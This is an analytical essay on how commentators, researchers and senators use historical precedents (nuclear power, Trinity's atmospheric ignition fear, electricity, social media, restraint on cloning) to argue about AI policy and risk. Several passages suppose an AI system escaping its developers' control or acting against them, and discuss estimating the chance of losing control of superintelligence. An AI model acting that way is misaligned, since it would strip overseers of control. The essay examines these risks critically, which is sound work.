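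The economist John Quiggin (2023) objects to the nuclear example on different grounds. He observes that new nuclear plants had barely kept pace with closures, while the world was adding around 400 gigawatts of solar power a year, almost as much as the total capacity of all its nuclear plants. He thinks solar is the best example of technological optimism coming true, and that Andreessen missed it because he reads sources that pander to his confirmation bias. Quiggin's figures are a good reason to doubt that nuclear power is the obvious answer today. They are weaker evidence about the past, because solar panels were far too expensive in 1980 to replace coal.

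Some critics who like technology draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023) agrees that calls for "de-growth" are ridiculous, but uses the nuclear passage to argue that other ideas on Andreessen's list of enemies are important for technological progress. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people who worry about AI, argued that if cheap energy means "a few chernobyls every decade", society won't allow it, however good the trade looks on paper. On this view, anyone who wants AI to spread quickly should want to prevent the first disaster, since it could set the industry back by a generation. Andreessen would presumably answer that the public's fear was the mistake, but he would still have to build AI in a country whose voters have that fear.

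The argument also works only if the harm of delay is comparable to the harm people fear, and nuclear power is a poor match for AI here because a reactor accident can force a city to evacuate but can't kill everyone. The world has about 8 billion people, of whom about 60 million die each year. Even if pausing AI for a year stopped it from saving all 60 million, which is far more than anyone could expect of it, the pause would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point, because that would save 80 million lives on average (1 percent of 8 billion). If the pause reduced the chance by only a hundredth of a point, it would save 800,000, and a plausible estimate of the deaths caused by delay could easily be higher. Whether a pause is worth it therefore depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Andreessen thinks there is almost no such risk to reduce, and the record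 of nuclear power can't show that he is right.

Mistakes of caution are often easier to correct, too. Andreessen himself writes that America can still build the nuclear plants it never built, "anytime we decide we want to". The deaths from coal smoke in the meantime are a real loss, but the country can still change its policy, whereas after an extinction nobody would be left to do so. An accelerationist can answer that some delays become permanent because an agency used to refusing approval rarely changes, and the decades since 1973 give that argument some support.

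### Nuclear weapons in Andreessen's essays

Safety advocates often cite the atomic bomb as the clearest case of a technology to fear. Andreessen mentions it several times, never as a warning. In the manifesto he quotes Thomas Murray of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who in 1953 called atomic weapons "our main shield against the barbarians", and adds that Murray was right. In the earlier essay he says the weapons helped end the Second World War and prevent a third. In the manifesto he also lists Oppenheimer with Frankenstein and the Terminator as modern forms of the Prometheus myth, which "haunts our nightmares".

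So he uses the bomb as a permissive precedent. There is a serious case for this, since the great powers have not fought each other directly on a large scale since 1945 and fear of nuclear war is a likely reason. But deterrence has lasted only about eighty years, with some close calls, and one failure could do more harm than all the wars it prevented would have done. His list of "patron saints" at the end of the manifesto also includes Bertrand Russell, who spent much of his later life campaigning against nuclear weapons.

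He uses the bomb in two further ways that are hard to reconcile. He argues against a ban on AI by saying that AI, unlike plutonium, is easy to obtain. It is "math and code", he says, and will be everywhere like air, so only a totalitarian world government could stop it from spreading. On China, he proposes the strategy that Ronald Reagan used to win the Cold War, which he describes as pushing for technological superiority as hard as possible. But if AI spreads like air, a lead over China will not last long, and a lasting lead would mean that governments can control some part of AI. He might reasonably reply that ideas spread while factories and skilled staff don't, but regulators could then regulate the factories and staff.

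The Cold War comparison also leaves out Reagan's arms control, though the essay is 7,000 words long. Reagan built up American forces, but in 1987 he also signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites.

Andreessen has an obvious interest in the debate, which he discloses at the end of his essay by saying that he and his firm are thrilled to back the engineers who build AI. Yet he treats other people's interests as disqualifying. He borrows an economic theory that compares movements for regulation to the alliance behind Prohibition, in which "Baptists" sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and "bootleggers" stood to profit from the ban. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, and that professional AI safety experts and risk researchers are "paid to be doomers".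 By that test, he should expect the same suspicion when he argues against restricting AI companies, because he invests in such companies.

His uneven scrutiny is better evidence of motivated selection than his investments are. He reasonably asks people who fear AI for a testable hypothesis and an observation that would prove them wrong. He doesn't ask the same of his own claim about panics, though it would be fairly easy to test. But he is just as optimistic about vaccines, air conditioning and the Green Revolution in farming. Someone who believes that technology nearly always does more good than harm would cite these precedents and reach this conclusion about AI even with no financial stake in it, as the shared-cause explanation predicts.

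### Electricity without the hurry

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, but they focus on how long electricity took to matter. In the standard account, the economist Paul David (1990) wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", adapting Robert Solow's joke about computers. According to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light at the turn of the century, about twenty years after the light bulb was invented, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories.

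The delay came more from how factories were organised than from the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft that drove all the machines through belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else, so they gained little. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey buildings. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, DeLong says the reorganisation took nearly half a century and needed new skills and business models as well as new layouts.

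Andreessen admires the years from 1880 to 1940, when, he says in Faster, Please!'s *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen*, inventors created much of the modern world. David's productivity slowdown, from 1890 to 1913, falls within those years. Both men are right about the period, because the benefits of electricity that Andreessen describes came after the delay that David describes.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the slow spread of electricity that AI's economic effects will take decades, because firms have to build products and change how they work. They still recommend preparing for catastrophic risks by making society more resilient, meaning better at withstanding harm and recovering from it, whatever its source. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal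 technology.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI belongs in the same category as electricity, the car and the internet. He accepted the argument about jobs but thought that AI's unpredictable dangers set it apart and could justify extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They conceded that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm.

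For misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on other precedents. One is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which they cite to show how much work nonproliferation takes. It required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They say AI has no such bottleneck, since rivals can match the best models within months. Amodei, who wants to stop chip sales to China, thinks chips are one. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip controls a modest measure that can't keep dangerous abilities out of general reach for long.

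They also recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software, wanted a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Their model for AI is the response to computer worms, in which defenders paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and patched software faster. For biology, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They admit that the early years of internet security were painful, that teenagers brought down major websites, and that government help might have reduced the damage.

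Worms are a reasonable guide to attacks that society survives and learns from. They are a weaker guide to a pandemic from an engineered virus, because people can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched, and weaker still to an AI system that acts against its developers. The concession about attackers also applies to an AI system that tried to cause harm, since it would not have to wait for firms to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can and should keep control of AI without any technical breakthrough, and that superintelligence, as usually described, is incoherent. Safety advocates reject this, so the electricity precedent can't settle the disagreement.

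The essay *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a view of labour similar to Amodei's. It concludes that if machines replace brains as well as muscle, even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison.

| Date | Speaker and forum | Precedent | Lesson drawn | Policy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Andreessen, essay | Panics over electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet | Alarm about new technology is irrational | Rely on existing criminal law and use AI for defence |
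| June 2023 | Andreessen, essay | Reagan's Cold War strategy | Technological superiority defeats a rival | Develop and spread AI as fast as possible |
| October 2023 | Andreessen, manifesto | Civilian nuclear power | Caution can be the catastrophe | Abandon the precautionary principle |
| April 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor, essay | Electricity | Technologies take decades to change an economy | Resilience, without drastic intervention |
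| May 2026 | Kapoor and Narayanan, reply to Thompson | Nuclear non-proliferation and controls on encryption | Restricting access is costly and tends to fail | Public investment in resilience |

Electricity is therefore cited in support of two different but overlapping programmes. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk sum up his policy as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", and Andreessen also wants AI to spread through the economy. Both oppose broad limits on what companies may release. They differ over speed and the role of government. Andreessen wants to drive AI into the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can", while Kapoor and Narayanan want public money, early warning systems and better-run agencies, and support requirements for transparency and audits.

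Conversely, someone can reject the precedent and keep much of the policy. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor have no good reason to infer that AI is like past technologies from the claim that its impacts arrive gradually. It also calls their view of AI as a mere tool deeply wrong. Yet the essay says their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is not normal, America must not slow its defensive work while its adversaries speed up their offensive work. Someone who knew only that the essay rejects the comparison with electricity would probably have expected it to call for a pause.

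## Safety advocates: nuclear weapons, the Trinity test and pandemics

Safety advocates usually compare AI with dangers that could kill a large part of humanity. On 30 May 2023 more than 300 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement. It said that the whole world should make it a priority to lower the chance of AI wiping out humanity, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories named in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed.

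The signatories were comparing AI, pandemics and nuclear war as priorities. How much attention a danger deserves depends on its likelihood, its severity and how much anyone can do about it, so two dangers can deserve equal attention for different reasons. Pandemics, for example, are sure to recur but very unlikely to kill everyone. Someone who put the chance of AI causing extinction at 1 percent could sign alongside someone who put it at 50 percent. The signatories didn't claim that AI would kill people the way a virus or a missile does, and CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* pointed out that they didn't explain how AI would threaten humanity at all. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that he kept the text short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry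 Leaders Warn in Open Letter*.

The Center's headline went further than the sentence by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which most readers would take as a comparison of how big the two dangers are.

The sentence is incomplete as an argument from precedent. It depends on AI being able to cause harm on a global scale, which Andreessen denies, and the only reason it gives him to change his mind is the list of signatories. Their support is some evidence, since many of them knew the technology well and several had money to lose, but they could have given the same testimony without mentioning pandemics or nuclear war.

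Hendrycks drew more definite lessons in the press release. He said that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that people should set up institutions for AI before it catches them off guard. But in 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the country best prepared for a pandemic, and more than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. Preparing early is still sensible, but the pandemic does not support relying on institutions that exist mainly on paper.

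He also wanted people to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed. Leo Szilard pressed other physicists to stop publishing on chain reactions, and by 1940 American journals were holding papers back. Safety advocates can admire his foresight, but Szilard also wrote the 1939 letter to Roosevelt that helped start the American programme to build the weapon he feared.

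Hendrycks's third lesson was that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Robert Oppenheimer was gloomier. When he was asked in 1965 about talks with the Soviet Union to halt the spread of nuclear weapons, he said they were twenty years too late and should have happened the day after Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. The two countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty three years later, and most states have never built a bomb. So the talks came too late to stop the first five nuclear powers, but they helped limit further spread. Historians disagree about how much of the peace since then came from agreements and how much from luck.

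### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Trinity has become a precedent because of a fear that arose three years before the test. In 1942, about eight physicists were working on bomb theory at Berkeley when Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described the episode in a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan. Horgan published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

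Air is mostly nitrogen. Teller thought that in the heat of the explosion two nitrogen nuclei might collide hard enough to fuse, for instance into oxygen and carbon, and release a lot of energy. If that energy made more nitrogen fuse, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. By his account, he soon convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer when he came back.

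At Los Alamos, Teller asked Emil Konopinski to study whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a secret report. Like an ordinary fire, the reaction could spread only if each newly heated region produced energy faster than it lost energy, so they compared the two rates.

The energy gain came from fusing nuclei. To estimate the energy loss, the physicists calculated how quickly hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which then radiate it away as other charged particles deflect them. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating the air nearby. Where the physicists didn't know a quantity, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they met with enough energy, and that every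 fusion would release about as much energy as the most worrying reaction could.

Even on these assumptions the losses always exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which the physicists called the safety factor, was very large at lower temperatures but fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, which they found disquieting. But to sustain the reaction, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to such temperatures, and no bomb then under consideration could do that. The Trinity bomb had something like a hundred million times too little usable energy. At these temperatures electrons would also transfer energy to the light passing through the hot air, which would increase the losses further.

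Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating reaction "is likely to be started", whatever the temperature. At the end of the report they were a little less sure. They left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and asked for more work because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence unsatisfactory. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, did that work and ruled out ignition of the air or the oceans under any circumstances. They found that the sea would ignite only if it contained twenty times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, than it does, and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb in it.

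Since the report came after the test, it can't show exactly what the physicists knew on 16 July 1945. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain the air would not ignite, and had worried only that a part he helped to design would fail. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had some reason to make the first test look riskier by comparison. Before the test, Fermi had jokingly taken bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, thought for a moment that it had, because the flash lasted longer than he expected.

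### Compton's three in a million

The number people attach to this story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in The American Weekly. She reported that Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". She wrote that calculation put the chance slightly lower. Horgan's addendum and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) both give the figure as one in three million, which is about a ninth of Buck's figure.

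Bethe rejected the number altogether. After Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived it in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He later told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's much better ones. The 1946 report supports Bethe on one point, because it contains no probability from which anyone could derive three in a million. A safety factor of 1.6 means that the air loses energy 1.6 times as fast as it gains it, and turning that into odds would require a separate judgement about possible errors. It is also suspicious that an estimate of something so uncertain falls just below the limit.

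Bethe had been less absolute in the 1940s. Time reported that he told a Senate committee it seemed "extremely unlikely" that bombs could ignite the air or sea. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" and said the question needed examining in great detail. Most probably, the physicists thought the chance was negligible and never put a number on it, and Buck's three in a million is at best a standard that Compton remembered, or came up with, many years later. Some people now treat that figure as a limit for AI risk despite these doubts.

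### Recklessness or care

On one reading of the Trinity test, a few scientists accepted a risk to everyone alive without asking anyone else. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, used this reading in a July 2026 comment on an open letter about the pace of AI development. Zhao wrote that Manhattan Project scientists thought they might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere and ran the test anyway, and feared that rivalry with China would push AI developers to take similar risks.

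Some of this is wrong. The physicists were worried about nitrogen, and the leading theorists had dismissed the danger well before the test. But Zhao's point about competition has some support. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had to press ahead because German scientists might build a bomb first, and they set out to quantify the risk while the work continued. The Trinity test went ahead even though Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

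The complaint that nobody asked also has some support. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, found no evidence that the scientists had raised the risk with civilian leaders. Hitler apparently did hear about it. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was unhappy at the thought that the Earth he ruled might become a glowing star. Inside Science says Germany gave up on the bomb mostly for logistical reasons rather than out of caution. In 1946, before a planned underwater test, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked exceedingly weak.

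Bethe's answer would be that there was no risk to ask anyone about. He was right about the physics, but in 1945 the public was still exposed to the chance that he had made a mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord has done the most to make this worry precise. In *The Precipice* (2020) he dates humanity's power to destroy itself from Trinity. Ten years earlier, in a paper with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, he had argued that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. The full probability has two parts:

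P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose, for illustration, that an argument puts the risk of disaster at three in a million if it is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 percent chance of disaster if it is, then the possibility of a flaw contributes a risk of ten in a million, over three times the calculated risk. When the calculated risk is tiny, checking the argument is more useful than refining the number.

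Bethe gave a reason to take the second part seriously. He told Horgan that in 1942 the group thought an atomic bomb might very easily ignite liquid deuterium, and later learned that this was very difficult. Some of the best physicists in the world could therefore be wrong about a closely related question in the same year. But their mistake was to think ignition was easier than it is, so it does not suggest that they were underestimating the danger to the atmosphere.

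Others cite Trinity as an example of care. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told the Guardian in May 2025 that AI companies should calculate the risk before they act, as the bomb's builders did. He wants each company to work out the "Compton constant", the probability that it will lose control of a superintelligent system. He said it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it", and that if several of them agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules. He himself calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

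AI companies would find it hard to match this calculation. Konopinski and his colleagues understood the forces involved and could list the main ways in which hot air loses energy. No comparable equations exist for whether an AI system will escape its developers' control. Any figure would depend heavily on judgement, and a company could choose assumptions that produced a reassuring one. It would help to exaggerate the danger wherever there is uncertainty, as the physicists did, and this may be the part of their method that transfers best to AI. It would also help to publish the assumptions, which the Manhattan Project did not do.

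Tegmark chose an odd name, since by Bethe's account Compton never saw the calculations and his famous number came from a misunderstanding. This doesn't undermine the proposal, because asking companies for a calculated estimate is reasonable whatever Compton told Buck.

Two years earlier, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) had compared unaligned superintelligence to a large asteroid on its way to Earth. He argued that people would probably launch a mission to deflect an asteroid, but that they met the danger from AI with denial, mockery and resignation. However, astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and show their working to doubters, whereas much of the argument over AI is about whether the danger exists at all. The Compton constant can be seen as an attempt to provide a comparable calculation for AI.

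Zhao and Tegmark disagree about whether the scientists in 1945 were reckless or careful, but they draw compatible lessons. AI companies should either avoid the scientists' mistake or match their care. Since both readings support caution, the history probably didn't persuade either of them to be cautious.

### Precedents of restraint

Safety advocates cite a different kind of precedent to answer the objection that nobody can stop a technology once it is possible. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by more than 33,000 people, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter listed examples of technologies that society had already paused: human cloning, editing genes that children would inherit, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it.

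These examples show that restraint is possible, but it held better in some cases than in others. Nobody is known to have cloned a person. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for it. The United States stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments in 2014 and lifted the pause three years later. Eugenics fits least well, because governments sterilised people for decades before most of them stopped.

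None of the four precedents offered companies profits close to those from AI, or gave governments the same military advantage. Few people want to clone themselves enough to break the law, whereas hundreds of millions already use AI. The precedents are good evidence that restraint can work, but weaker evidence that it would work for AI. Arms control agreements would be a harder test of restraint, since the states that signed them gave up weapons they wanted.

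In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go beyond calls for a pause and argue for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Several of their precedents concern how hard it is to engineer something that must work the first time. They discuss space probes, which engineers can't repair after launch, nuclear reactors, where a reaction can grow faster than operators can respond, and computer security, where an opponent looks for the one flaw the designers missed. In each field, skilled people failed despite trying hard. Those fields later improved by learning from failures such as lost probes and wrecked reactors, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first failure with superintelligence to be fatal, leaving no chance to learn from it. Someone who expects early failures to be small and survivable could cite the same three fields as grounds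 for optimism.

Some advocates prefer gentler comparisons, such as aircraft and medicines. In a New York Times essay of March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. They also noted that drug companies can't sell a medicine before testing its safety. Like Amodei's proposal to copy aircraft certification, these comparisons put the burden of proof on the seller.

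The plane analogy makes the estimates sound firmer than they are. Aircraft engineers can draw on crash records and wing tests, while AI researchers who estimate the chance of extinction are mostly giving an informed opinion. The analogy also fits badly with more hardline advocacy, because regulators routinely approve planes and drugs. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody currently knows how to make superintelligence safe, regulators would have nothing to approve.

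### The employees' letter of July 2026

Zhao was commenting on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. On 28 July, they asked Washington to back joint work between countries on ways of controlling how fast AI advances, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. They worried that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it.

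The joint statement mentions no earlier technology. The omission may not mean much in a text of only a few paragraphs, but it does show that people can argue for restraint without a precedent. Several signatories offered their own precedents in personal comments. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, which brought both benefit and risk. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people had "better be intentional" about how they introduce it. Weidinger, who supports restraint, thus used Huang's favourite comparison to ask for something quite different from what he wants.

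Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". The comparison is more informative than most because it specifies a mechanism. A chain reaction grows if each fission causes more than one further fission on average, continues steadily at exactly one, as in a power station, and dies out below one. For AI, the question is whether each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Teller's question about the atmosphere had a similar form, and in that case the energy losses exceeded the energy produced. Researchers can use Gao's comparison to decide what to measure, but it doesn't provide the answer or any evidence that a faster cycle of improvement would end in a loss of control.

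| Date | Speaker and forum | Precedent | Lesson drawn | Policy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, open letter | Human cloning, inherited gene editing, gain-of-function research, eugenics | Society can pause a dangerous technology | Six-month pause in training the most powerful systems |
| May 2023 | Hendrycks, press release | COVID-19 and nuclear cooperation | Build institutions early, and countries can cooperate | Global action on extinction risk |
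| May 2025 | Tegmark, Guardian interview | Calculations before Trinity | Calculate the risk before acting | Companies estimate the chance of losing control |
| July 2026 | Zhao, comment on the employees' letter | Trinity | Rivalry leads people to take terrible risks | International tools to pace AI development |
| July 2026 | Weidinger, comment on the same letter | Electricity | A transformative technology needs deliberate introduction | The same |

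### Matthew Barnett's objection

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, argued that safety advocates should mostly stop using analogies as arguments. He listed ten he had come across. A few resembled historical precedents, such as Hinton's comparison of AI takeover to nuclear war, in which everybody loses. Most involved minds or creatures, including aliens and octopuses. Barnett complained that people often picked these comparisons for the image they evoked, without looking for the most natural one, and called them "chosen selectively".

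Barnett's main example came from Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, who had likened training an AI system to raising a baby chimpanzee that may be charming when young and tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee illustrates how a system could seem friendly and turn out not to be, but denied that it shows this is likely. He also thought that safety advocates were quick to find flaws in comparing AI to a toaster or to Google Maps, and should examine their own comparisons as strictly. If he is right, they are open to the same criticism as Andreessen, who also scrutinized comparisons unevenly.

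Several readers disagreed with Barnett. One said that nobody accepts every analogy, and that rejecting the ones you think irrelevant is just good judgement. Cotra had explained that she rejected the Google Maps analogy because people wrote code to make Google Maps do what they wanted, and nobody produces modern AI systems that way. Another reader pointed out that Cotra's interviewer had raised the idea of AI as a tool in the same conversation, so listeners did hear an alternative. Barnett replied that this was a weak version of what informed optimists believe. A third reader argued that Barnett's own method, extrapolating from current trends, also depended on comparisons, which he had left unstated. The most practical suggestion was that writers should compare their preferred analogy with its best rival and explain why they favour it.

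The choice between the chimpanzee and the dog depends on whether training an AI system is more like upbringing or more like breeding, though nobody in the exchange quite said so. A chimpanzee raised in a house is still a wild animal, while people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with them. Barnett expects developers to inspect AI systems, select among them and shape them to fit into human society, which is close to breeding. Cotra stresses that a trained system may be alien underneath, however well its trainers have treated it. Barnett could therefore sincerely find the dog the more natural comparison, and Cotra the chimpanzee, as the shared-cause explanation predicts.

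Barnett accepted that past cases can serve as evidence if someone collects all the relevant ones, not just those that suit a conclusion. Neither the Future of Life Institute's four technologies nor Andreessen's old newspaper articles meet that condition. A complete list of alarms would also have to count as false the fear that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere, but neither Zhao nor Tegmark uses the story this way.

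## Regulators and legislators: social media, product safety and international agencies

When US senators began holding hearings on AI in 2023, they repeatedly cited their own failure to act on social media. On 16 May Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut opened the first of six hearings called "Oversight of AI". He said that Congress had faced the same choice over social media and "failed to seize that moment". Several colleagues agreed, according to the official transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Richard Durbin recalled that the government's instinct had been to stay out of the new industry's way. Lindsey Graham described a mother who complained three times that an app was being used to bully her child, lost the child to suicide and could not sue. Chris Coons expected the consequences of AI to exceed those of social media "by orders of magnitude".

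At that first hearing Blumenthal wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He also wanted bans on some uses and liability for harm. By the second hearing, in July, he had concluded that the country needed a new agency. A further volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) records that he wanted licences for companies doing high-risk work, outside audits, and public research into ways of stopping an AI system that had got out of control. He and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, had also introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the 1996 law under which websites are mostly not liable for what their users post.

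Part of what the senators regret is an early law. Congress passed Section 230 eight years before Facebook existed, which slightly complicates their claim that they acted too late. Amy Klobuchar came closest to saying this in July, when she said Congress had done some things "for maybe good reasons at the time" and then did nothing more. Her account supports revisiting laws regularly at least as well as it supports writing them quickly.

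Social media is also an odd precedent for catastrophe. Its harms built up over years, researchers still disagree about how much it damaged teenagers' mental health, and Congress can still change the rules. Blumenthal was worried about much worse harms, including an AI system that could develop a pandemic virus on its own. He could reply that the precedent concerns Congress rather than the technology, and that legislators who delayed over a slow problem will probably delay over a fast one. That inference is fair, but it doesn't help estimate how likely such a virus is or decide how much risk a licence should allow.

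Hawley made a different argument from the same case. He pointed out that the companies were the same ones, "Google, again", Microsoft and Meta, and that Congress had talked about them for years without passing anything significant. His comparison assumes only that firms which once put profit ahead of users will do so again, so AI needn't resemble a news feed. It is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no social media record, though Microsoft and Google had invested in them.

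### Bombs, reactors and a gold rush

The senators also used nuclear precedents, but mostly for other purposes. Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which he credited with spreading knowledge and liberty, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us". He said nobody knew, because the answer was partly up to Congress. Precedents are usually cited as evidence for a policy, but Hawley treated AI's resemblance to the printing press as something good policy would bring about. This is a reasonable way to talk about goals, but it means that neither comparison is evidence about AI.

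Graham cited nuclear regulation as a model for an AI agency that could issue and revoke licences. He said the bomb had "put a cloud over humanity" but nuclear power might help with climate change, and that nobody can build a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Andreessen blames caution for the reactors America never built, so he would presumably see such licensing as the problem.

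Durbin set nuclear examples aside because the government had been involved in nuclear technology "from day one, at least in the United States", a difference that advocates of nuclear models often overlook. He was right, since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made fissile material a government monopoly and private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. The government therefore loosened its control of an industry it had started, whereas an AI agency would have to take control of one that private firms already run.

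In July Blumenthal cited the Manhattan Project and the Moon landing as proof that "we know how to do big things", by which he meant controlling AI. He compared AI development to the Gold Rush, when everybody was after gold and there were few law enforcers. He concluded from this that a pause was not going to happen and that somebody had to provide the law. The first conclusion doesn't follow very well from the second, since a government able to police AI development could presumably also halt some of it.

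### What Leach's study of the hearings found

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined all six hearings, in which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. The later hearings dealt with legislation, journalism and election deepfakes. The witnesses at the last one, on 17 September 2024, had left the industry or studied it from outside (Hendrix 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*). Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented. She then marked passages, most about three lines long, grouped them into themes, and wrote memos on which understandings of AI the speakers shared.

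She found three: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and what she calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building a technology that serves American values. She argues that industry witnesses introduced these ideas and senators took them up, often without the original caution. Altman, for instance, had said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer, but Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". She thinks the belief in inevitability led senators to rule out slowing AI down before considering it, and she quotes Blumenthal's Gold Rush remark as an example.

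Leach coded broad narratives rather than precedents, so her results don't measure how often senators cited social media or the atomic bomb. The warning about social media isn't among her three themes, although at least four senators gave it at the first hearing. Someone who coded precedents in the same transcripts would have described the hearings as more anxious than she did.

Her evidence also only weakly supports her conclusion that ideas passed from industry to senators. She gives representative quotations but no counts, and she says ten of sixteen participants were from industry, which doesn't match the 21 witnesses. In one of her examples, Senator Cory Booker used the image of the AI genie being out of the bottle at the first hearing, before William Dally of Nvidia used it at the third. The image is a cliché, so neither man needed to learn it from the other.

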